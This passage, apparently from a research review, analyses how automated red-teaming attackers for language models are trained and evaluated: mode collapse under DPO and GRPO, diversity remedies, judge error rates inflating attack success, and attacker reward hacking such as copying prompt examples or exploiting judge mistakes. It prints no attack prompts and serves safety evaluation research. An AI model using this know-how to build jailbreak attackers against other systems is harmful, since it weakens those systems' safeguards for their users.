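Hu and colleagues use the strictest rule, so their winning prompts are almost certainly reliable attacks. They choose the losing prompts from those with three or fewer unsafe responses out of five. A prompt that works half the time has an 81% chance of falling in that range, so DPO may train the attacker away from it. This makes sense if the developer wants attacks that work on the first try, but less sense for testing a public chatbot, where a user can repeat a prompt until it works.

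Repetition helps with graded scores as well. Let the candidates' true average scores have variance $\sigma_q^2$, and let the score of a single response vary around its candidate's average with variance $\sigma_e^2$. With $m$ responses per candidate, the share of the variance in measured scores that reflects real differences is

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2/m}.$$

If the noise variance is four times the real variance, this share is 20% with one response, 56% with five and 93% with 50.

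Freenor and colleagues also tested whether trying each attack repeatedly leads to a better attacker. They paired each attack with the one closest to it in meaning and kept the pairs whose success rates differed by more than a threshold. They showed these pairs to a language model, which wrote ten possible additions to the attacker's instructions, and kept the addition that produced the highest average success rate. For comparison, they ran a version using pairs in which one attack had succeeded and the other had failed on a single try. Both versions improved the attacker, but the one based on repeated tries improved it more.

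This supports repeated sampling, but the first method chose its pairs using 50 times as many responses as the second. With the same number of responses, the second could have tried 50 times as many different attacks and might have found closer pairs. The experiment also used a single target model and changed the attacker's instructions, not its weights. Cleaner pairs could plausibly help DPO too, but a developer would have to weigh that against having fewer distinct candidates.

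### Why rewarding success narrows the output

Suppose attack A succeeds 40% of the time and attack B 30%. Using each half the time gives an expected success rate of 35%, and using only A gives 40%. Maximising expected reward therefore means dropping B, even though a developer would benefit from knowing about both weaknesses. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) describes the end point, called mode collapse, as an attacker that generates a single high-reward prompt with high probability.

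A KL penalty weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. DPO builds on a formula for the best attacker under this penalty. By that formula, an attacker that starts out equally likely to use A and B ends up using them in the ratio $\exp(0.1/\beta)$ to 1. A gets 73% of the prompts when $\beta = 0.1$, and the ratio rises to about 22,000 to 1 when $\beta = 0.01$.

Tava measured the narrowing by having the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 held-out behaviours, converting them to vectors and averaging the distances between attacks for the same behaviour. After 24 updates, the three runs had kept 63%, 61% and 63% of the untrained attacker's spread, while success rates had risen sharply. In two runs, the spread had first increased, to 141% and 166% of its starting value. After eight updates, the three runs stood at 108%, 84% and 79%, so a developer who stopped there could have concluded that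 the problem was mild.

A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), looked for the cause and found that the attacker narrowed faster when the target was frozen. It kept 50% of its spread after 12 updates, compared with 89% when the target also learned. This is evidence against the explanation that the attacker narrows because the target learns to block some attacks, leaving fewer that work. The comparison rests on one run per condition, but the gap is larger than the differences between the three earlier runs. The result matters because many trained attackers face a frozen target.

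From the first update onwards, successful attacks were also more alike than the full set of attacks for the same behaviour. An attack was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if its nearest neighbour in the previous round had succeeded than if it had failed. Attacks that began with the most common four-word opening were 5 to 16 points more likely to succeed than those that didn't. So the attacks become less varied partly because some of them exploit a real weakness, and each update then produces more candidates like those.

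Methods that train on preference pairs should have the same problem, since their winners come from the same narrow set. Simple imitation seems to cause it too. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned an attacker on strategies that had worked against Vicuna-7B, the average similarity between its strategies was 0.86, compared with 0.70 for an attacker that was only given four examples in its instructions. The difference was similar for three other targets.

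Offline ranking may be less likely to reduce variety, because the attacker's output never becomes its next training data. Xu and colleagues measured variety with Self-BLEU, which counts the word sequences that prompts in a set share, so a lower score means more variety. On prompts about gender, TroubleLLM scored 0.029 with RQMF and 0.030 without it. RQMF therefore did not reduce variety in this test, although the test covered one topic and a training run of only two epochs.

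### Supplying varied openings and contexts

Xu and colleagues expected TroubleLLM to write similar prompts for the same context, so they also trained it to continue truncated prompts. A developer can then take openings from a larger collection of text and have TroubleLLM complete them.

Tava's result on shared openings suggests that varying the opening is sensible, since an attacker can't settle on one if the developer supplies a different one each time. It could still steer every opening towards the same ending. Xu and colleagues didn't train a version without the continuation task, so the task's effect is unknown. Training without the contexts that specify a style of attack raised the Self-BLEU score to 0.033, a bigger change than removing RQMF caused.

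Varied contexts may be the least risky remedy, because they don't require changing the reward. Padmakumar and colleagues built 36,220 instructions for the NVIDIA attacker by combining each adversarial goal with specific examples of it and suggested ways of disguising the request. The attacker tended to follow these suggestions, and its successful attacks were only slightly less varied than those of the untrained model. Tava left strategies out of the instructions so that the attacker had to choose its own, and that attacker lost almost 40% of its spread. The two experiments differ in too many ways to prove that the instructions made the difference. An attacker that follows suggested disguises is also less likely to discover new ones.

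### The trade-off between likelihood and success

ASTPrompter's likelihood term, weighted by $\gamma$, discourages a different kind of drift, towards unnatural text. Hardy and colleagues report prompt likelihood as perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the negative of the mean log-likelihood per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the geometric mean of the token probabilities was one in 20.

Among several attackers trained with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, those with a lower $\gamma$ drew unsafe responses more often but wrote less likely prompts. At $\gamma = 0.25$, the perplexity was about 39, compared with 21 for an untrained copy of the model, while the share of unsafe responses rose from 2.6% to 39%. Hardy and colleagues describe the change in perplexity as almost none, which understates it, because the average token became only a little over half as likely as before. Still, the attacker's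 prompts were quite natural compared with human-written attacks from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, which had a perplexity of about 72.

Within each method's output, however, the more likely prompts succeeded more often. This is consistent with the curve, which compares attackers trained with different weights. A prompt can be more effective because it is simple and natural, even though training an attacker only for success moves its prompts towards unusual text overall.

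The exact position of the curve is uncertain. The main results come from one seed, and another table in the paper gives a perplexity of about 24 for the same attacker and target, with a mean unsafety score of 0.23 instead of 0.43. The gap may come from a different run or setting. It fits the general trade-off, but it is so large that small differences between points on the curve probably mean little.

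The likelihood term also doesn't ensure variety, because an attacker that wrote the same very ordinary sentence every time would score well on it. Hardy and colleagues didn't measure variety, and they saw no clear relationship between the weights in their reward and the strategies the attacker used.

### Removing near-duplicates

Hu and colleagues measured the variety and naturalness of prompts, and their results suggest that the two can conflict. To increase variety, they converted the winning prompts to vectors and repeatedly deleted one of the two most similar until 2,000 remained per policy. To make prompts more natural, they added preference pairs in which both prompts succeeded but the winner had a lower perplexity under a model trained on real user prompts. They measured variety as the number of distinct topics in a sample of up to 1,000 successful prompts per policy. They measured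 naturalness as the perplexity of real user prompts divided by that of the attacker's prompts, so a higher score is better.

| Training data per policy | Average ASR | Topics | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| 2,000 winners, sampled uniformly | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| 2,000 winners, reduced from 3,000 | 54.9% | 216 | 0.441 |
| 2,000 winners, reduced from 5,000 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
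| 2,000 uniform winners and 1,000 naturalness pairs | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |

Ordinary DPO training slightly reduced the number of topics. Removing near-duplicates from a pool of 5,000 nearly doubled the number of topics and lowered success by 3.7 percentage points. The naturalness pairs lowered success by more and also reduced the number of topics, so a developer who wants variety shouldn't rely on a likelihood term.

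The comparison with the untrained attacker is a little unfair. When an attacker had fewer than 1,000 successful prompts, Hu and colleagues counted the topics in however many it had, so attackers that succeeded more often had more prompts to count topics in. The comparisons between trained attackers are more convincing because their success rates are close.

This remedy needs thousands of successes to choose from, and Hu and colleagues collected 100,000 responses per policy to get them. When only one of 16 candidates succeeds, there is nothing to remove.

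### Rewarding variety directly

Online methods more often add a variety term to the reward. Padmakumar and colleagues first collected reference attacks from the untrained Qwen3-8B model. During training, a new attack earned a higher reward if it was less similar, on average, to those attacks. This variety term and the usual reward had equal weight.

In one run, with Qwen3-8B as the target, the attacker trained with the variety term did slightly worse on familiar goals than the one trained without it, but better on unfamiliar ones. Its successful attacks were even more varied than the untrained model's. Another run, with Gemma as the target, added the variety term to the settings that had worked best without it. Training collapsed, and the attacker almost never succeeded. Padmakumar and colleagues had no explanation for the collapse and too little computing time to try other weights for the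 term.

GRPO's normalisation may have contributed. If failed attacks also earned the variety term, then in a group where every attack failed, variety alone would decide the ranking, and the attacker would learn to write text unlike the reference attacks whether or not it served the goal. With five candidates per group and the untrained attacker's success rate of about 34%, every attack would fail in 13% of groups. If the success rate fell to 10%, that share would rise to 59%, so a drop in success could lead to further drops. Liu and colleagues describe a similar drift in AUTO-RT, where exploration moves towards the other parts of the objective once nearly every response is safe.

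The size of the success reward could also matter. It is 1.0 in the main text but 0.2 in the appendix on these runs. The lower figure may be a misprint, but if it's correct, differences in similarity could outweigh success even in mixed groups.

Another weakness is that the term measures how far new attacks are from the old ones, but not from each other. An attacker could keep earning a high variety reward by repeating a single attack, as long as that attack was unlike anything in the reference set. Comparing each attack with others from the same group or with recent successes would avoid this.

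AUTO-RT instead tests a prompt on the target only if its strategy differs enough from earlier ones. Otherwise, the system stops and applies a penalty. This saves target responses and prevents a repeated strategy from making up for its lack of novelty by succeeding. The attacker still has to find strategies that are both new and effective, so rewards remain sparse. Penalties can also be hard to tune. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) cites an earlier attacker, AdvGRPO, whose developers struggled to penalize collapse without making the attacks worse.

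*Stable-GFlowNet* changes the objective. It trains the attacker to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, so attacks A and B from the earlier example would get 57% and 43% of the prompts. This keeps the weaker attack in use, but it requires meaningful scores, because a ranking alone doesn't determine how much more often A should appear. The attacker can also write mostly bad prompts if they far outnumber the good ones. If 100 good prompts each have a reward of 0.8 and a million bad ones each have 0.001, an attacker that follows the rule exactly writes a bad prompt 93% of the time. Raising the rewards to a power greater than 1 before taking proportions would reduce this, but it would also reduce variety somewhat.

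All of these remedies depend on how the developer measures variety. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports that attackers can satisfy a diversity term by rewording a few strategies, while their coverage of unseen attacks stops improving. In examples from *Active Attacks* (2025), an attacker with a novelty reward and another trained to sample in proportion to reward each produced differently worded prompts that all fell into one hazard category. The paper's own method found attacks in six of 11 categories. Self-BLEU would miss this narrowing almost entirely, and distances between sentence vectors might catch only part of it, so a developer should also count how many categories and strategies the successful prompts cover.

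## How success is measured and how judges distort it

A published success rate depends on the judge as well as the attacker. If the judge's error rates stay constant, the success rate can still show whether an attacker is improving. But training rewards the attacker for whatever the judge counts as a success, including its mistakes, so the measured rate can rise even when the target's responses are no more harmful.

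### Measures in use

Researchers report five main kinds of measure:

- the mean toxicity or harm score of the responses, which Hardy and colleagues used for ASTPrompter
- the share of responses whose score passes a threshold, such as the 0.5 that Perez and colleagues chose
- a judge's verdict on whether the response achieved a stated harmful goal, which a polite response can do and an insulting refusal can't
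- the output of a programmatic detector, which searches the response for a fixed pattern, such as program code or a stock refusal phrase
- human ratings against written criteria.

Even measures based on the same scores can rank two attackers differently. Suppose one attacker draws ten responses that all score 0.45, and another draws three that score 0.95 and seven that score 0.02. The first attacker has the higher mean, 0.45 to 0.30. If responses scoring above 0.5 count as successes, the first attacker's success rate is 0% and the second's is 30%. With the threshold of 0.1 that Casper and colleagues used for toxicity, the rates are 100% and 30%.

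*Automated Progressive Red Teaming* (Jiang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) applied three measures to the same attacks. It compared APRT, an attacker fine-tuned on its own successes, with three existing methods. GCG adds optimised strings of characters to a request, AutoDAN evolves readable prompts, and ReNeLLM rewrites a request and places it inside a scenario. The first measure was ASR. The second was an "attack effectiveness rate" (AER), the share of responses that one model scored as unsafe and another as helpful. The third was a rating by people, who counted general advice without specific details as a failure. The table shows the results against GPT-4o.

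| Method | ASR | AER | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 38.8% | 0.6% | 1% |
| AutoDAN | 28.8% | 22.9% | 18% |
| ReNeLLM | 82.1% | 39% | 35% |
| APRT | 59.4% | 46% | 50% |

ReNeLLM had the highest attack success rate (ASR), but human judges rated APRT the most successful. GCG had a higher ASR than AutoDAN, but the judges found that it almost never worked. The ASR was probably calculated by searching responses for stock refusal phrases, as in the earlier work that Jiang and colleagues cite. This method counts a confused or useless answer as a success, and it can also miss harmful responses that open with a warning. Such misses may explain why APRT's ASR against another target, Vicuna, was only 37.5% when human judges found 70% of its attacks successful.

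Across the 18 combinations of method and target in the paper, ASR differs from the human rating by an average of 18 percentage points, and AER by 4. AER is the better substitute for human judgement, although it was 14 points below the human rating for APRT against Claude 3.5.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparisons of attack success rates often fail to support conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger, because the rates measure different things or don't measure what the conclusion is about. The first problem can occur within a single paper, as it does in the NVIDIA results. The best attacker succeeded 85% of the time on familiar goals, as judged by a language model, and 29% of the time on unfamiliar goals, as judged by garak's detectors. These two figures don't show how much of the drop comes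 from the change of judge.

A low ASR doesn't prove that a target is safe, either. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a systematization of research on prompt attacks, tested 20 attacks on 11 models. One model, Ministral-8B, gave harmful answers to 55% of plain harmful requests. When 16 of the attacks rewrote those requests, the average fell to 25%, partly because the model couldn't understand the rewritten versions. Developers should therefore also report the rate for plain requests.

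### What a judge's errors do to a measured rate

Let $\theta$ be the true share of unsafe responses. The judge's true-positive rate, $t$, is the share of unsafe responses that it flags, and its false-positive rate, $f$, is the share of safe responses that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is then

$$m = t\,\theta + f\,(1 - \theta).$$

| True rate | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Measured rate | Flagged responses that are unsafe |
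|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 10% | 14% | 32% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 18% | 50% |
| 5% | 90% | 30% | 33% | 14% |

Between the first two rows, the true rate doubles but the measured rate rises by less than a third. In the last row, the attacker has learned to write prompts that produce harmless responses the judge wrongly labels unsafe. The target is as safe as in the first row, but the measured rate has risen from 14% to 33%. A developer who saw only that rise would probably conclude that the training had worked.

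False positives matter most when the target is well defended, because nearly all its responses are safe and the judge could wrongly flag any of them. Even a target that never gave an unsafe response would have a measured rate of 10% with the judge in the first row. Missed failures matter less here. If the true-positive rate in that row fell from 90% to 70%, the measured rate would only drop from 14% to 13%.

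A developer who knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$\theta = \frac{m - f}{t - f}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the error rates from a calibration set, a sample of responses that both people and the judge have labelled. In the first row, the correction turns 14% back into 5%. But it fails if the developer calibrates the judge before training and the attacker then changes the false-positive rate. In the last row, correcting with the old false-positive rate of 10% would turn 33% into 29%, although the true rate is still 5%.

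For this reason, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends against using one calibration set for several models by default, and recommends reporting judge quality for each model as $J$, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. In the example, $J$ falls from 0.8 to 0.6 during training. A change that large is a strong sign that the old calibration no longer applies.

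### How reliable judges are

A judge's verdict can depend heavily on which prompt it is given with the response. Hong and colleagues tested this with an attack in which an assistant model disguises a harmful request before it reaches the target, Qwen3-8B. They saved the target's responses and had the HarmBench classifier, which decides whether a response carries out a given behaviour, judge each one twice. Given the disguised prompt, the classifier marked 83% to 94% of the responses as harmful, depending on which of four assistants had written the prompts. Given the original request, it marked 3% to 18% of the same responses as harmful. The gap for each assistant was between 71 and 87 percentage points.

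The ranking of the assistants also changed. GPT-4o mini appeared to write the most successful attacks when the input was the disguised prompt, but Vicuna-13B did when it was the original request. A GPT-4.1 mini judge that read only the responses also ranked Vicuna first.

No people labelled these responses, so it's unclear which version of the classifier was more accurate. An alarming prompt may make a harmless response look worse, while a judge that sees only the original request may miss a harmful answer to the disguised one. The judge that read only the responses marked 27% to 61% of them as harmful, but those figures could be wrong too. The test covered only one attack on one target, with about 100 responses per assistant. The gap would probably be smaller for attacks that leave the original request easier to recognise.

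*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with human labels under two changes that are routine in red teaming. New attacks may produce distorted text, and new targets write differently from the models on which developers validated the judge. Judges consistently had a low AUROC, which is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful response above a randomly chosen harmless one. A coin flip would achieve 0.5. How much a new attack worsened a judge's performance also depended on the target, so a judge's performance on one combination of attack and target is weak evidence of its performance on another.

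A low AUROC is a serious problem for ranking methods, because they can't correct for a judge that scores harmless responses above harmful ones. However, AUROC also counts comparisons between responses to unrelated requests, so a judge may do better when it only compares candidates within one context.

#### Agreement with people on rankings

Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, compared how people and language models rank responses to the same prompt. Seventeen pairs of Penn State students ranked responses from three small models by harmfulness, or marked them as harmless, which gave 984 usable prompts. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then did the same task. Atil and colleagues measured agreement with rank-biased overlap, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for rankings with nothing in common. The language models' rankings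 scored 0.53 to 0.60 against the students' rankings and 0.70 to 0.79 against each other.

Atil and colleagues conclude that language models aren't yet as good as people at this task, but the evidence is somewhat mixed. Two of the researchers also ranked responses to 85 of the prompts, and their overlap with the students was only 0.66. On the same prompts, Claude's overlap was about the same with the students, at 0.67, but lower with the researchers, at 0.57. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from people having different ideas of harm. The three models used as judges also date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

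The students also marked more responses as harmful than the judge models did. Of one small model's responses, the students marked 61% as harmful, while Claude, the closest judge, marked 56%. Judges can therefore understate harm as well as overstate it. An attacker trained with a lenient judge would get no reward for failures that people consider serious.

### Reward hacking

Padmakumar and colleagues trained attackers on one goal at a time, with a single garak detector as the reward. Besides making vague requests for a script, an attacker could earn the reward by copying an example from its own instructions, without finding anything new.

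With rubrics and 15 goals, the researchers found almost no reward hacking, but they checked only by reading samples of the attacks, which would reveal a crude trick but could miss a subtle one. The results on unfamiliar goals are better evidence, because the trained attackers also beat the untrained model there according to garak's detectors. If the attackers had only learned to fool the rubric judge, their scores on a different kind of measure probably wouldn't have improved.

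The detectors also make mistakes. The malware detector counted some responses as successful attacks even though the target had refused the exact request and supplied only related code. It missed code in many attacks that it marked as failures, because it handled Python poorly and had no patterns for PowerShell. Some unfamiliar goals had a success rate of zero because the attacker's instructions described a slightly different goal from the one the detector checked.

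Jiang and colleagues report that their reward models tend to become less accurate as attacks become more sophisticated. They used the same two models to choose training examples and to calculate AER, so their attacker could have learned the models' mistakes. There is little sign that it did, because APRT's success rate against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 was higher when judged by people than when measured by AER. Reward hacking would have pushed AER above the human figure.

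### Safeguards

#### A different judge for testing

A developer can test the attacker with a judge that wasn't used in training. In the earlier example, the training judge's false-positive rate rose to 30%, which raised the measured success rate to 33%. With a second judge whose false-positive rate stayed at 10%, the measured success rate would still be 14%. The widening gap between the two measurements would show that the training judge's false positives were inflating the result.

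Checking one judge with a second works only if the two make different mistakes. Atil and colleagues found that language models agreed with each other more than with people, so a second language model may well share some of the first one's errors. On familiar goals, Padmakumar and colleagues tested their attackers with a larger Qwen model but kept the same rubrics, so this test would not have caught a badly written rubric. On the unfamiliar goals they used detectors, which were a stronger check.

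#### Human checks

Hong and colleagues call for test sets that people have checked, with false-positive and false-negative rates for each judge. Estimating these rates precisely takes many labels. If a judge wrongly flags 20 of 200 responses that people labeled safe, the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate runs from about 6% to 14%. If that judge also catches 90% of harmful responses and measures an attack success rate of 14%, the true success rate could be anywhere from zero to nearly 10%.

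It's often more efficient for people to check the flagged responses directly. If the judge flags 14% of responses, and people find that 32 out of 100 flagged responses are unsafe, then about 4.5% of all responses are both flagged and unsafe, with an interval of roughly 3% to 6%. People also need to read some unflagged responses to find failures the judge missed. Even if 100 of these were all safe, up to about 3% of the unflagged responses could still be unsafe, which would add as much as 2.6 percentage points to the 4.5% estimate.

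The labelled responses should be ones that the final attacker's prompts elicited, since training may have changed the judge's error rates. For some goals, the labellers also need expertise. Padmakumar and colleagues say they would have preferred human evaluation, but many of the responses to unfamiliar goals needed specialists to judge whether they were really harmful.

#### Several seeds and confidence intervals

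Repeating each prompt, as Freenor and colleagues did, averages out randomness in the target's responses but not in the attacker's training. Averaging out training randomness requires training the attacker several times with different random seeds. Suppose three runs have success rates of 30%, 38% and 46%. A confidence interval for the middle run alone, based on 1,000 test prompts, would be about 35% to 41%. The interval for the average of the three runs is about 18% to 58%, because three runs are too few to estimate precisely how much training results vary. A paper that reports only the narrow interval from one run can make a method look far more reliable than it is.

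*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* asks researchers to state which sources of randomness a confidence interval covers, such as the choice of test prompts, the calibration sample or repeated runs of the judge. Hong and colleagues used the bootstrap to cover the choice of prompts. They drew 100 prompts at random from their set of 100, allowing repeats, and recalculated the results. They did this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

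None of these intervals accounts for bias in the judge. Hong and colleagues tested a defence called RPO, which adds an optimised safety instruction to each prompt. RPO raised the attack success rate by 3.2 percentage points (interval 2.1 to 4.3) according to their main judge, but lowered it by 2.0 points (interval 0.7 to 3.5) according to a check for refusal phrases. Both results are statistically significant. More test prompts would narrow the intervals but would not show which judge was right.

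## Whether ranking raises the rate of unsafe responses

Attackers trained on ranked prompts draw unsafe responses from the target much more often than the models they started from. It's far less clear how much of the gain comes from ranking. Only Xu and colleagues trained the same attacker with and without ranking, and they didn't measure how often the target's responses were unsafe. The other studies compare a trained attacker with an untrained one, or with one trained on different data.

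### The experiment that would isolate ranking

A clean test would start with one attacker, one set of contexts and one pool of candidate prompts, with each prompt scored on the target's responses. The developer would train several copies of the attacker on that pool for the same number of steps, changing only how each copy uses the scores. The success rates in this table are invented.

| Version | What it learns from in each context | Success rate |
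|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Nothing | 20% |
| Random imitation | One candidate picked at random | 28% |
| Winner imitation | The top-ranked candidate | 38% |
| Full ranking | The top-ranked candidate, plus a ranking loss over all candidates | 42% |

A paper that compared only the untrained and fully trained attackers would report a gain of 22 percentage points. Eight of those points would come from training on examples of attack prompts, regardless of the target's responses. Another ten would come from using the scores to choose which prompts to imitate, much as Perez and colleagues did with a filter in 2022. Only four would come from the ranking loss, which also trains the attacker on the lower-scoring candidates.

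Choosing winning prompts and learning from losing ones both depend on ordering the prompts, so both could count as ranking. But ordinary fine-tuning can already train a model to imitate the winning prompts. To show that a ranking loss is worth its extra complexity, a developer has to compare it with that kind of fine-tuning.

Online attackers can't share a pool of candidate prompts, because each one writes its own. The developer would instead allow each version the same number of responses from the target, and should allow the untrained attacker that number too. If training uses 100,000 responses, the fair alternative is to test 100,000 prompts from the untrained attacker and keep the ones that work. That might be enough for a developer who only wants a list of failures.

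The test would also need held-out contexts, a judge that played no part in training, and repeated runs. If success rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation of four percentage points, the developer would need about 17 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true four-point gap, or about four runs of each to detect a ten-point gap. The main results below don't include repeated runs, so small differences in them are weak evidence of a real difference.

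### Removing the ranking term

Xu and colleagues came closest to this test. They trained BLOOM, an open model with 7 billion parameters, as the attacker, once with RQMF and once without, then compared the two versions' prompts about gender. RQMF raised what they call effectiveness from 8.28 to 9.60, a gain of 16%. Training took 8 to 10 hours on one GPU and updated a number of parameters equal to about 5% of the model's total. The experiment dates from early 2024, and all its models are now long out of date.

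Xu and colleagues measured effectiveness by toxicity rather than attack success rate. They asked ChatGPT what it thought of each test prompt, then scored its comment with the Perspective API, a Google toxicity classifier. Scores run from 0 to 1, so 9.60 is presumably an average of 0.096 written as a percentage. An average that low suggests most of the comments were mild, but it doesn't show how many, if any, were unsafe.

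Asking ChatGPT for its opinion of a prompt also weakens attacks that only work if the model follows them, such as telling it to play a role. ChatGPT's comment can also score as toxic because it repeats offensive words from the prompt to condemn them. RQMF could therefore have raised the score by making the prompts more offensive, without making ChatGPT behave any worse. Xu and colleagues could have checked this by reporting the toxicity of the prompts.

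Testing on ChatGPT is also a problem because the ranking scores came from BELLE's responses, and the paper gives no test results for BELLE. Since RQMF treats ChatGPT as the safe reference, a test on BELLE would have measured the effect the training aimed for, and would probably have shown a larger one.

Xu and colleagues also give no error bars for this comparison. They sampled 500 prompts per topic for their main results, and presumably did the same here. If the toxicity scores had a standard deviation of ten points, which is plausible for an average near ten, the difference of 1.32 would be about twice its standard error. That would be borderline evidence of a real difference between these two trained attackers, and weaker evidence about RQMF in general, because another training run could have come out differently.

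It's also unclear what the version without RQMF learned from, because the fine-tuning loss uses the scores too. If Xu and colleagues removed only the ranking loss, they compared full ranking with winner imitation, the comparison that matters most. If they stopped using the scores altogether, they compared full ranking with something closer to random imitation, and the whole gain could come from better examples.

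When Xu and colleagues removed the contexts that specify a style of attack from the training, effectiveness fell nearly as much, to 8.46. The gap between 8.46 and 8.28 is too small to show which component contributed more.

#### Against the prompts it learned from

TroubleLLM's training prompts came from SafetyPrompts, so that collection makes a natural yardstick. The table compares the effectiveness of the two sets of prompts.

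| Topic | SafetyPrompts | TroubleLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 9.87 | 9.60 |
| Religion | 6.81 | 7.10 |
| Race | 7.76 | 7.64 |
| Profession | 9.71 | 9.99 |
| Average | 8.54 | 8.58 |

TroubleLLM scores higher than SafetyPrompts on two topics and lower on two, and their averages are almost identical. On gender, the attacker trained without RQMF scored 1.59 below SafetyPrompts, and RQMF closed most of that gap. But an attacker that learns from the more misleading prompts in a collection should beat the collection's average, and TroubleLLM only matched it. Xu and colleagues could have tested the top-ranked prompts from SafetyPrompts directly. The similarity score would be at fault if those prompts scored no higher than the rest, and the training would be at fault if they scored much higher.

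Human ratings also showed little difference. Three annotators rated toxicity from 1 to 5 for 100 prompts from each method, and TroubleLLM averaged 2.66 against 2.64 for SafetyPrompts. With 300 ratings per method, raising six of them by one point would produce that difference. The paper describes these as ratings of ChatGPT's responses, but the question shown in the paper asks how toxic "the sentence" is, so the annotators may have rated the prompts instead. They didn't rate the version of TroubleLLM trained without RQMF.

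TroubleLLM can write new prompts for a chosen keyword or topic, which a fixed collection can't. Matching human-based prompts while doing so is useful, but it isn't evidence that ranking made the attacks stronger than the starting material.

A brief search for the method's name and the paper's title found no independent replication of RQMF. The evidence for its effect on attacks therefore consists of one pair of numbers for one topic.

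### Comparing with other ways of training

ASTPrompter's results look much stronger. Hardy and colleagues compared ASTPrompter with four other sources of prompts, using Llama-3.1 8B without chat or safety training as the target. Llama Guard 3 scored every response, and the table shows the share that scored above 0.5.

| Source of prompts | What it learned from | Unsafe responses | Mean unsafety |
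|---|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | Ranked pairs and some RealToxicityPrompts data | 39.0% | 0.425 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | RealToxicityPrompts | 7.4% | 0.113 |
| AdvPrompter | Its own successful prompts | 5.7% | 0.071 |
| Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | Written by people | 3.0% | 0.084 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1 8B | Nothing | 2.6% | 0.062 |

The fine-tuned model learned to continue text in the style of RealToxicityPrompts and never received feedback from the target. ASTPrompter also used that dataset, so if the dataset alone could produce a high success rate, the fine-tuned model should have had one too. Its success rate was 7.4%, so feedback from the target probably mattered. But ASTPrompter's training also included online sampling, a reward for natural prompts and conversations of up to three turns, and this comparison can't separate their effects from that of the ranking.

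AdvPrompter, an earlier trained attacker, is closer to winner imitation. As Hardy and colleagues describe it, AdvPrompter trains on the prompts that drew toxic output, without ranking them against failures. The 33-point difference would be stronger evidence for learning from losers if the two attackers had not also differed in other ways. Hardy and colleagues ran AdvPrompter with its published default settings, although its developers had designed it for attacks on chat models. AdvPrompter also used a different search procedure and trained only a small set of added weights. A version of ASTPrompter that imitated the winner of each pair and ignored the loser would have been a better comparison, and it would have needed little new code.

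AdvPrompter may also have had trouble learning early in training. Only 2.6% of the untrained model's prompts drew unsafe responses, so an attacker that learns only from successes has few examples at first. Comparing candidates has an advantage here because ASTPrompter can learn from a pair in which both prompts fail, although such pairs mostly teach it to write natural text.

The main result comes from a single seed. The paper elsewhere reports a lower mean unsafety score for ASTPrompter, 0.227, which is still twice the score for supervised fine-tuning, compared with nearly four times in the main results. ASTPrompter's lead is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. The attacker was also trained on Llama Guard 3's scores, so Llama Guard 3's mistakes could inflate ASTPrompter's result more than the others.

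#### The same data with and without the losers

Diao and colleagues compared a preference loss (DPO) with fine-tuning on only the preferred responses, using the same data, but they trained SEAS's target model rather than its attacker. After one round, DPO lowered the attack success rate on their test set from 62.2% to 21.4%, while fine-tuning left it slightly higher, at 67.9%.

That difference is large, and there is some reason to expect a similar one for attackers. The attacker in SEAS wrote the losing prompts itself, so making them less likely corrects what it actually tends to write. However, the result may understate how well imitating the winners works. The fine-tuned model didn't improve at all after the first round, but the learning rate may have been too low or the training too short, and the model did improve after a second round.

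In Yuan and colleagues' cleaner test on chat responses, adding the ranking loss to training that imitates the winners helped only modestly. These two results suggest that losing examples contain useful information, but neither involves attack prompts.

### Comparing the attacker before and after training

The remaining studies measure the same attacker before and after training. This holds the starting model fixed, but it counts every effect of training as an effect of ranking.

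#### SEAS

SEAS's attacker had already learned what attack prompts look like before any DPO, so learning this cannot explain any increase in attack success after DPO. The table shows attack success rates against the original target, which had no safety training. In each column, the attacker and the target were built from the same model.

| Attacker | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 54.89% | 32.89% |
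| After one round | 88.21% | 51.36% |
| After two rounds | 91.28% | 55.56% |
| After three rounds | 95.17% | 57.00% |

Most of the gain came in the first round, when DPO raised the success rate by 33 points with Llama and 18 with Qwen. The later rounds added less, but this isn't a fair measure of their value, because Diao and colleagues collected the later pairs against targets that had since undergone safety training. The attacker was therefore learning to beat different targets. The Llama attacker also had little room left to improve against the original target.

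The first-round gain is more credible because it was replicated with another base model. But no attacker was trained to imitate the successful prompts from the same round, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from ranking. There would have been plenty of prompts to imitate, since more than half of the original Llama attacker's attempts already succeeded. Llama Guard 2 selected the winners and apparently also judged the tests, so some of the gain could reflect its errors.

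#### Jailbreak-Zero

Hu and colleagues raised Gemma 3's average attack success rate from 21.1% to 56.2% by training it on ordinary DPO pairs. The number of safety policies for which more than 10% of prompts succeeded also rose, from nine to 13 of the 14. Combining the steps for variety and naturalness lowered the average to 48.4%, but that attacker was still better than the untrained one on every measure they used.

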